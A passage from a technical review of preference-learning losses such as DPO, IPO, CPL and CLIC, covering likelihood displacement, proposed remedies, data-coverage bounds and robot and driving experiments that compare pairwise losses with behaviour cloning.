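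*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents cases like this and calls the effect likelihood displacement. Probability can move from preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. In one case, training a model to refuse unsafe prompts made it less likely to refuse. The paper attributes the failures to pairs whose two responses are similar, as measured by a score computed from the model's internal representations. Removing the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores prevented the failure. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several other papers also attribute the effect to similar responses, although each measures similarity differently. It also cites evidence that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and lost probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

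Sometimes the preferred response should lose probability, though. If the reference is uniform over the three Great Wall answers and the target is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the probability of the bare "no" should fall from 0.33 to 0.30, even though people prefer it to "yes". The preferred response in a pair may be the better of two poor ones. The standard measure of success, the accuracy of DPO's implied preferences, doesn't distinguish a correct fall from a faulty one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that this accuracy depends on how the policy has reweighted the two responses relative to the reference, and that it can rise while both lose probability.

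### What each remedy settles

Researchers have proposed many remedies for different parts of the problem. The table assumes a few separate actions, as in the three-action example.

| Remedy | Limits an action that nobody compared | Keeps the margin finite when labels agree |
|---|---|---|
| Weight λ below 1 on the rejected side | only if labels conflict | no |
| Cloning term on preferred actions | yes | no |
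| Cloning term on all recorded actions | yes | yes |
| Reference policy | no | no |
| Constraint on probability mass | yes | depends on the constraint |
| Squared loss | no | yes |

Setting the weight λ to 0.5, with α = 1, breaks the tie between the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), giving them losses of 0.88 and 1.43 respectively. Hejna and colleagues introduced λ to break such ties, although their Proposition 2 covers two comparisons under one policy rather than two policies on one comparison.

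This changes the optimum slightly. If two people in three prefer action 1 to action 2, the best policy gives action 1 a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.67. A larger drawback is that λ doesn't break the tie between policies when everyone agrees. Any policy that never takes the rejected action, such as (0.2, 0, 0.8), then has a loss of zero for every λ above 0. λ does help in the robot example, where the best centre at λ = 0.5 is (6, 8) rather than infinitely far away, but that still overshoots the correction by its full length. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses a related idea for language models. A gate inside the margin weakens the rejected response's contribution in certain cases, so that the preferred response continues to receive a training signal.

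Hejna and colleagues also try adding a behaviour cloning term, −log π(a|s) averaged over the recorded actions, to the CPL loss. Any probability on unrecorded actions then increases the loss. Because the average includes rejected actions, the margin between preferred and rejected actions is also finite. If everyone prefers action 1 to action 2, α = 1 and the two terms have equal weight, the optimal policy gives action 1 a probability of 0.75, action 2 a probability of 0.25 and the unrecorded action 3 a probability of 0.

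The drawback is that this term makes the policy imitate the data even where the comparisons already determine a better policy. In the Great Wall example, the three pairs of answers are equally common, so each answer appears equally often in the recorded actions, and the term pulls the policy from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) towards a third each. Cloning only the preferred answers, as Xu and colleagues do for translation, pulls it towards (0.51, 0.36, 0.13) instead. DPO-Positive, which *Gradient-Gated DPO* lists among existing remedies, only stops the preferred response from losing probability.

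Even with a reference policy, the DPO loss does not determine how likely the trained policy is to give a response that nobody compared. The objective behind DPO penalises departures from the reference on every response, but the loss contains only the responses in the data. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues give an example with a uniform reference over three responses and comparisons of only two of them. Infinitely many policies minimise the DPO loss in this example, and the same is true of IPO. Their proof that IPO has a single solution requires the data to include every response the reference could give.

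Starting training *at* the reference helps more. Suppose each Great Wall answer has its own logit, the reference is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), β = 1, and people compare only the two "no" answers. Gradient descent raises the first logit and lowers the second by the same amount, giving final probabilities of (0.28, 0.21, 0.50). "Yes" stays at about 0.50, which seems sensible because nobody compared it with anything. But this result depends on the starting point and the separate logits, and it isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

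**A constraint on probability mass.** Asadi and colleagues supply the missing equation directly. For some steadily increasing or decreasing function φ, they require

φ(π(a+|s)) + φ(π(a−|s)) = φ(π_ref(a+|s)) + φ(π_ref(a−|s))

The two probabilities can't then move in the same direction, and Asadi and colleagues prove that the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. If φ is the logarithm, the product of the two probabilities stays fixed, and in their example (0.02, 0.01) becomes (0.063, 0.0032). If φ(x) = x, the sum stays fixed and the result is (0.0286, 0.0014). In practice they replace the logarithmic constraint with a penalty, which adds log(π/π_ref) for the two responses and squares the total. This needs no extra passes through the model. They report better results than ordinary DPO on two datasets, with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

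However, the constraint can rule out the policy DPO is meant to find. With the reference (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and β = 1, the optimal Great Wall policy is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). The wrong answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.19, so both "no" answers become more likely. A constraint on the pair of "no" answers forbids this. It reduces accuracy somewhat on well-covered prompts but protects poorly covered ones. Most chatbot prompts are poorly covered, with only one pair each.

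**The squared loss.** IPO keeps the margin finite by changing the policy's target, and it changes the target even when labels are noisy. With β = 1, if a fraction p of people choose a+, a lone pair settles at m = p − ½. For the explained "no" against "yes", p is six in seven, so the margin is 0.36 instead of the true reward gap of 1.79. With the same β, a uniform reference and equally common pairs, IPO gives (0.39, 0.34, 0.27) rather than (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Lowering β sharpens the policy, but IPO would still rate a response that wins 99% of the time barely above one that wins 95%. This is a reasonable choice only for someone who doubts the Bradley–Terry model.

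Researchers are still looking for remedies that stay closer to the original derivation. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), which cites eleven earlier papers on falling probabilities, studies penalties that could replace the KL divergence.

### Coverage and the shape of the loss

Missing comparisons and unanimous labels have something in common mathematically. The curvature of the CPL loss, as a function of log π, is

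α² XᵀDX

where D is a diagonal matrix with one entry, σ(m)σ(−m), for each comparison. The loss is flat in a direction if no comparison depends on it, which is a matter of X. It is *nearly* flat if every comparison that does depend on it already has a large margin, which is a matter of D. Each entry of D is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and only 0.0025 at a margin of 6.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) shows that the curvature of the loss and the coverage of the data limit how good the trained policy can be. Coverage means how well the data represent the responses that a good policy would give. The paper's bound applies to DPO, IPO and many variants, and it doesn't use the substitution of policy for reward from which DPO is derived.

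Curvature matters because training only guarantees a loss close to the minimum. If the DPO loss is within 0.001 of its minimum, the policy's margin is off by at most about 0.09 when the correct margin is 0, but could be off by around 0.9 when the correct margin is 6. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so its error doesn't grow with the margin. Coverage matters because an accurate margin on the recorded responses is little evidence of accuracy on responses that the data don't contain.

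Agarwal and colleagues tested some of these predictions on a summarisation benchmark. IPO's squared loss did better than DPO's logistic loss, and removing the reference policy made results slightly but consistently worse. They attribute IPO's advantage to its curvature, but it could also come from IPO's lower target, since the two losses have different optimal policies.

Citing earlier work, they note that methods trained only on a fixed dataset can't in general match the best policy RLHF could find by sampling new responses. They measure success against a weaker policy, though for DPO with Bradley–Terry labels it is the regularised optimal policy.

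For sequential problems, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that some coverage of the target policy is unavoidable. It also gives a method that needs only such partial coverage. The method fits a reward to the preferences, keeps every reward that explains them nearly as well, and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of these. In the three-action example, the third action's reward could be almost anything, so this method would avoid it, as cloning does. DPO and CPL have no corresponding step. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a bound for another pessimistic method whose leading term is of order

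H²√(C/n)

where H is the length of the task, n the number of pairs, and C a coefficient that grows as the data cover the optimal policy's actions less well. If C is four times as large, one needs four times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

Collecting new pairs from the policy during training is a more direct solution. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that a well-designed first dataset is enough to give near-optimal coverage in every later round. Even a badly chosen policy would produce pairs that help correct it. If training ended at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), 32% of the next round's pairs would compare the third action with one of the other two, and people's choices would then determine the third action's probability.

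## Experiments that compare preference losses with imitation

A rejected action gives the learner extra information, but a loss built only on comparisons can leave much of the policy undetermined. In the clearest experiments on which effect matters more, researchers train one policy on the preferred actions and another on complete pairs, with the same data and the same kind of network. Most of these experiments use simulated robots or cars, where successes are easy to count.

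### Cloning only the preferred segments

Hejna and colleagues ran this comparison on six tasks from MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer with a simulated robot arm. For each task, they trained a policy until it succeeded roughly half the time, recorded 2,500 attempts of 250 steps with added random noise, and sampled segments of 64 steps. To label the segments, they trained another policy to 100% success and used its value estimates to calculate regret. They built a dense dataset by comparing every pair of 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million comparisons, and a sparse one with 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons.

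CPL and its main baseline both first cloned all the segments, preferred or not. The baseline then cloned only the preferred segments, while CPL switched to the contrastive loss. Another baseline cloned the 5% of complete attempts with the highest true reward. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns are for the dense dataset and policies that receive positions rather than camera images.

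| Task | Policy that produced the data | Cloning the top 5% of attempts | Cloning preferred segments | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 55.6 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Button press | 15.6 | 18.2 | 21.6 | 24.5 |
| Door open | 54.0 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 |
| Drawer open | 60.1 | 61.3 | 62.6 | 83.6 |
| Plate slide | 34.4 | 38.6 | 41.6 | 61.1 |
| Sweep into | 42.3 | 49.2 | 51.9 | 70.4 |
| Average | 43.6 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 66.6 |

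CPL beat preferred-only cloning on every task. This was also true on the sparse data, where CPL averaged 67.9% and cloning 51.4%, and with camera images, where CPL led by about 11 points on both datasets.

The rejected segments also helped P-IQL, which has no contrastive policy loss and instead combines a reward model with reinforcement learning. It averaged 56% on the dense data and 63% on the sparse data. With camera images and sparse data, it averaged 64.9%, almost the same as CPL's 65.4%. So part of CPL's lead over cloning seems to come from using the comparisons at all, rather than from its particular loss.

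Preferred-only cloning is a weak form of imitation, though. If the pairs are random and the labels follow an exact ranking, a segment that is better than a fraction q of the others wins a fraction q of its comparisons, so its share of the preferred data is 2q times its share of the original data. The best segments' share roughly doubles, but the worse half still supplies a quarter of the training examples. This holds for both datasets, which may be why preferred-only cloning scored 51% on each.

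Cloning the top 5% of attempts is a stricter filter, but it leaves only 125 attempts, or about 31,000 steps, compared with 160,000 in the dense dataset. The experiments lack a baseline that uses the dense ranking to clone the best tenth or quarter of the *segments*, or to weight each segment by its rank. Without it, it is unclear how much of CPL's 15-point lead comes from lowering the probability of rejected segments and how much from making fuller use of the ranking.

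In another of their tests, which used a fixed set of 5,000 segments, adding more comparisons per segment improved CPL on every task except plate sliding. Extra comparisons hardly change which segments a cloned policy imitates, so the improvement presumably came from better information about the segments' relative quality.

The labels suit CPL because they follow the regret model it assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should also help P-IQL, since using the optimal advantage as a reward makes reinforcement learning easier. The labels also contain some error. Several ways of estimating the advantage are equivalent in theory but disagreed in practice, so the researchers chose the one that usually agreed best with the others. All the estimates also depend on MetaWorld's handwritten rewards, which don't always track success. For example, Cho and colleagues found that their own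 policy earned the highest return on door opening but had a relatively low success rate.

The CPL policy in these tests was also trained partly by imitation. The first 200,000 of its 500,000 training steps were behaviour cloning, and the weight on the rejected segment was λ = 0.5, which favours recorded actions. The initial cloning may not be essential. The main text says that it tends to help, but an appendix reports that performance can be higher without it.

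Each success rate is the peak of a learning curve, after averaging over neighbouring checkpoints and repeated runs. The same procedure applies to every method, but supervised methods can overfit, and someone who couldn't test the robot during training wouldn't know when to stop.

### Human labels and a related method

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL with human preferences. They used D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated bodies that walk or hop, with only 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. On one dataset for the Hopper, a one-legged body, CPL scored 109.1, higher than the competing methods. On one dataset for the two-legged Walker, it scored 48.3, while a competing method scored 76.6.

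So few comparisons can't cover much behaviour, and CPL didn't learn from them directly. The researchers reused code from An and colleagues that first trains a network to predict people's choices, then uses it to supply labels for training the policy, so the results depend on that network as well as on the loss. The competing methods learned reward models, so the test is also more informative about how CPL compares with reinforcement learning than with imitation.

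Removing the reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy. An and colleagues' method, direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO), also trains a policy from preferences without a reward model, and CPL's weight λ is adapted from DPPO's loss. *PAWS* (2026), a paper on another preference method, reports results for DPPO on MetaWorld with the modifications that CPL used. DPPO succeeded only 9% to 17% of the time on pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate and sweeping. Preferred-only cloning scored above 40% on four of those five tasks in the CPL experiments, but the preference data were different, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

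### Taking the loss apart

A driving experiment separates the contributions of the preferred and rejected actions more carefully. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a policy while an expert watches and takes over when necessary. Their method, PPL, is different from Cho and colleagues' policy-labeled preference learning, which has the same initials.

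Before the car acts, a simulator predicts where it will be over the next ten steps if it repeats its proposed action. If the prediction includes a crash, the expert takes control. The expert's actions are stored in a dataset, and the policy is trained to clone them. The method also stores a preference pair, with the expert's action as a+ and the car's proposed action as a−, and attaches copies of it to the next few predicted states. The full loss is the cloning loss plus a preference loss, which is CPL's loss for a single action with α = 0.1.

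The expert chose a+ for the current state and never saw the car in the predicted ones, so it is an assumption that the copied labels still hold there. Suppose the car is drifting towards a barrier and the expert steers left by 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. Three steps later, the car would be closer to the barrier and the right correction might be 0.5. Cloning 0.2 in that state would teach the policy the wrong action, but steering left by 0.2 would still be better than driving straight on.

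The ablation tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, and a neural network in place of the human expert. Each version had 10,000 steps of training data, including the steps that the expert controlled.

| Version | Success rate (%) | Steps controlled by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81 | 1,800 |
| Cloning term only | 42 | 2,000 |
| Preference term only | 4 | 5,800 |
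| Cloning a+ from the preference data | 36 | 1,900 |
| Random action as a− | 38 | 2,300 |
| Random action as a+ | 45 | 2,200 |
| DPO as the preference term | 80 | 1,600 |
| IPO as the preference term | 35 | 2,600 |
| SLiC-HF as the preference term | 32 | 3,000 |

The full method succeeded almost twice as often as cloning alone. The extra states in the preference data don't explain the improvement, because cloning a+ from that data gave a success rate of only 36%. The same labels helped when the policy learned from them as comparisons, as the barrier example suggests. It is unclear from the description whether the version that cloned a+ also kept the expert's original demonstrations, so the two versions may differ in more than how they use the labels.

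The choice of rejected action mattered too. Replacing the car's own proposed action with a random one lowered success to 38%. The policy probably already gives most random actions a low probability, so lowering that probability further teaches it little, whereas the car's proposal is an error it was about to make.

Without the cloning term, the method failed almost completely. A shortage of expert actions wasn't the cause, since the expert had to control more than half of the steps. Cai and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy drifting too far from the demonstrations. This fits the earlier calculation, where a single correction pushed the centre of a robot's policy away without limit.

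DPO performed as well as the simpler preference loss, but it needed a reference policy. The researchers trained that policy by cloning 10,000 expert demonstrations, more than five times as much expert data as the full method used. DPO's 80% success rate is therefore not evidence that it learned from fewer expert steps.

IPO used the same reference and did much worse, even though its finite target was supposed to make training more stable. Cai and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that the target is a poor fit for continuous actions. Suppose the policy and the reference are both Gaussian with a fixed spread of 0.3, the two actions in a pair are a distance d apart, and β = 0.1. IPO wants the log-odds of the preferred action to move 5 away from the reference. In the direction of the correction, the policy's centre then has to move by

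5 × 0.3²/d = 0.45/d

A small correction of 0.1 would require a movement of 4.5, far outside the steering wheel's range, while a large correction of 1 would require only 0.45. SLiC-HF, which did worst of the alternatives, also has a fixed target, unlike DPO and CPL. It stops training on a pair once the margin is large enough.

Copying the labels to more predicted states covers more of the situations the car might get into, but the expert's action becomes less appropriate in the later ones. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of the expert, with an error term for each effect. In MetaDrive, success rose as they increased the number of states from two to four, then levelled off and eventually fell with more states.

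With a real person as the expert, the full method reached 76% and the best competing method reached 46%. A policy cloned from 20,000 steps of human driving never completed a route successfully. The cloning-only version in the ablation reached 42% with a tenth as many expert steps, although its expert was a neural network. Collecting corrections where the policy makes mistakes may therefore matter about as much as the choice of loss. All of these tests were in simulation, and the ablation's expert could always provide a good action.

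### Corrections that contain errors

Li and colleagues were mainly concerned with imperfect teachers. They compared CLIC with cloning on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a square nut onto a peg, picking up a can, and lifting an object with two arms. A scripted expert corrected the robot whenever the robot's action differed from its own by more than a threshold.

CLIC's ball is the one described earlier. The experiments replaced the single half-space with the intersection of several, roughly a cone opening in the direction of the correction. The table gives percentage success rates for the nut task. "Random error" adds Gaussian noise to the teacher's action, "wrong direction" turns the correction by 45 degrees, and "nudge" gives only the direction of the best action.

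| Method | Accurate | Random error | Wrong direction | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC with cones | 93 | 93 | 87 | 94 |
| CLIC with balls | 96 | 86 | 91 | 0 |
| Cloning, diffusion policy | 95 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Cloning, energy-based policy | 73 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| Pairwise loss, energy-based policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIC, Gaussian policy | 63 | 24 | 16 | 7 |
| Cloning, Gaussian policy | 42 | 6 | 13 | 24 |

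With an accurate teacher, a cloned diffusion policy did about as well as CLIC. It succeeded at least 91% of the time on all four tasks, so learning from the rejected action could have improved it only slightly. With random error, the cloned policy's success rate fell to zero on the nut and two-arm tasks and to 47% on the can task, while CLIC with balls stayed above 85% on every task.

With random error, the cloned Gaussian policy fell from 99% to 3% on the can task and from 98% to 1% on the two-arm task. A Gaussian policy outputs a single average action, but the averaging didn't cancel enough of the error. The robot rarely sees the same state twice, so there may be too few corrections around each state to average.

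CLIC's version for Gaussian policies fell too, but only to 80% and 43% on those two tasks. It uses a ranking loss on several pairs built from each correction. Because both methods train the same kind of policy, this is probably the fairest comparison with cloning. On the can and two-arm tasks, CLIC's version had a large lead when the labels were noisy and no real advantage when they were accurate. On the nut task it led in both cases, by 21 points with accurate labels and 18 with random error.

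However, the random error follows a pattern that suits CLIC. Its standard deviation in each coordinate is about 71% of the distance between the robot's action and the best one, so larger corrections have larger errors. The radius of CLIC's ball is also proportional to the size of the correction. A person with a shaky hand might make errors of the same size however far the robot was from the right action, and the ball would then be too small for minor corrections.

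However, these errors are large enough to break the assumption behind CLIC's convergence argument. In two dimensions, a plain half-space would contain the best action only about 63% of the time. CLIC still succeeded at least 88% of the time on the block-pushing task, so it evidently works even when some sets exclude the best action, presumably because training averages over many corrections. The sets also have soft edges, and the success rate on the nut task fell steeply when Li and colleagues made those edges nearly sharp.

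The width of the cone affected performance as expected from the geometry. When corrections on the nut task were accurate, cones wider than 120 degrees did worse because they admitted too many bad actions. When corrections were off by 45 degrees, cones narrower than 90 degrees did worse because they could exclude the best action.

A method can tolerate noise without rejected actions, because a good model of the teacher's errors can also indicate how far to trust a label. Ambient Diffusion Policy clones the teacher's actions but allows for corruption in them. With random error, it scored 95% on the can task and 91% on the two-arm task, close to CLIC's scores, but only 48% on the nut task.

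The nudge results are the strongest evidence against cloning, because a nudge produces an action that is better than the robot's but usually not good. A cloned diffusion policy scored zero on three tasks and 6% on block pushing. CLIC with balls scored zero on all four, since a small ball around a nudged action can't include the best action, while CLIC with cones scored between 85% and 98%. But D-COACH, the Gaussian clone in that column, was designed for nudges, and it reached 69% on the can task and beat CLIC's Gaussian version on the nut task.

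In another test, a person taught a real robot to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. On the hardest starting positions, CLIC succeeded 80% of the time, the cloned diffusion policy 30% and the cloned energy-based policy 10%, with only ten attempts each. All three methods learned from the same recordings, which contained corrections of mistakes CLIC had made during its own training. That might favour CLIC, although a version of CLIC trained from scratch on the recordings did about as well as the original.

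### Why pairwise losses succeed in some studies and fail in others

The pairwise loss failed on three of CLIC's four tasks under every kind of feedback, but pairwise losses beat behaviour cloning in the MetaWorld and driving experiments. The most likely explanation is that the experiments used different policy classes.

A Gaussian policy with a fixed spread can adjust only its centre in each state. To make a+ more probable relative to a−, training has to move the centre towards a+'s side, which also raises the probability of other actions on that side. An energy-based policy can raise a+ and lower a− without changing anything else. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem with one state, two-dimensional actions and six or seven corrections. The pairwise loss left high probability on large regions with no data. Behaviour cloning put separate peaks on the noisy labels, and CLIC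 produced a peak near the best action.

The results from simulated robots are consistent with this explanation. With accurate corrections, the Gaussian version of CLIC, which also uses a kind of pairwise ranking loss, succeeded 99.5% of the time on the can task and 93% on the two-arm task. The energy-based policy with a pairwise loss never succeeded on either. Diffusion policies are similarly flexible, which may explain why adding a DPO loss gave worse results than plain cloning in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*.

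CLIC's comparison is limited because its only pairwise method is Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which gives the teacher's actions lower energy than the robot's. Li and colleagues consider PVP representative because a direct translation of CPL into energy-based policies would be closely related to it, but they didn't test that translation. The results may also depend on the number of action dimensions. PVP reached 44% on block pushing, which needs movement only in a plane, and came second with 46% in the human driving test, which involves only steering and acceleration. In higher dimensions, a comparison leaves a larger region of actions open.

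A simple policy class isn't sufficient either, since the driving policy failed with the preference term alone. CPL may have avoided this because of its data. In a dense ranking, an average segment wins about half of its comparisons, so the updates that raise and lower the likelihood of its actions largely balance. The driving pairs always rank the expert's action above the car's, so nothing comparable pulls the policy back until it makes a new mistake. CPL's reduced weight on rejected segments also helps keep the policy from moving too far.

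The quality of the preferred actions explains much of the remaining variation. CPL's preferred segments came from mediocre policies, so a good clone of them would still be mediocre. CLIC's accurate teacher supplied actions close to the best, and a diffusion policy learned nearly everything from them by cloning. Comparisons helped most when the preferred action was better than the rejected one but still wrong, as with nudges and the copied driving corrections.

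The failure in the toy problem may not carry over to DPO on language models, even though they are as flexible as any of these robot policies. DPO normally starts from a model that already gives most of its probability to sensible text, whereas PVP had to learn from corrections which actions were sensible at all. In the SPIN experiments, which also started from a fine-tuned model, the DPO loss raised benchmark scores while further cloning lowered them.
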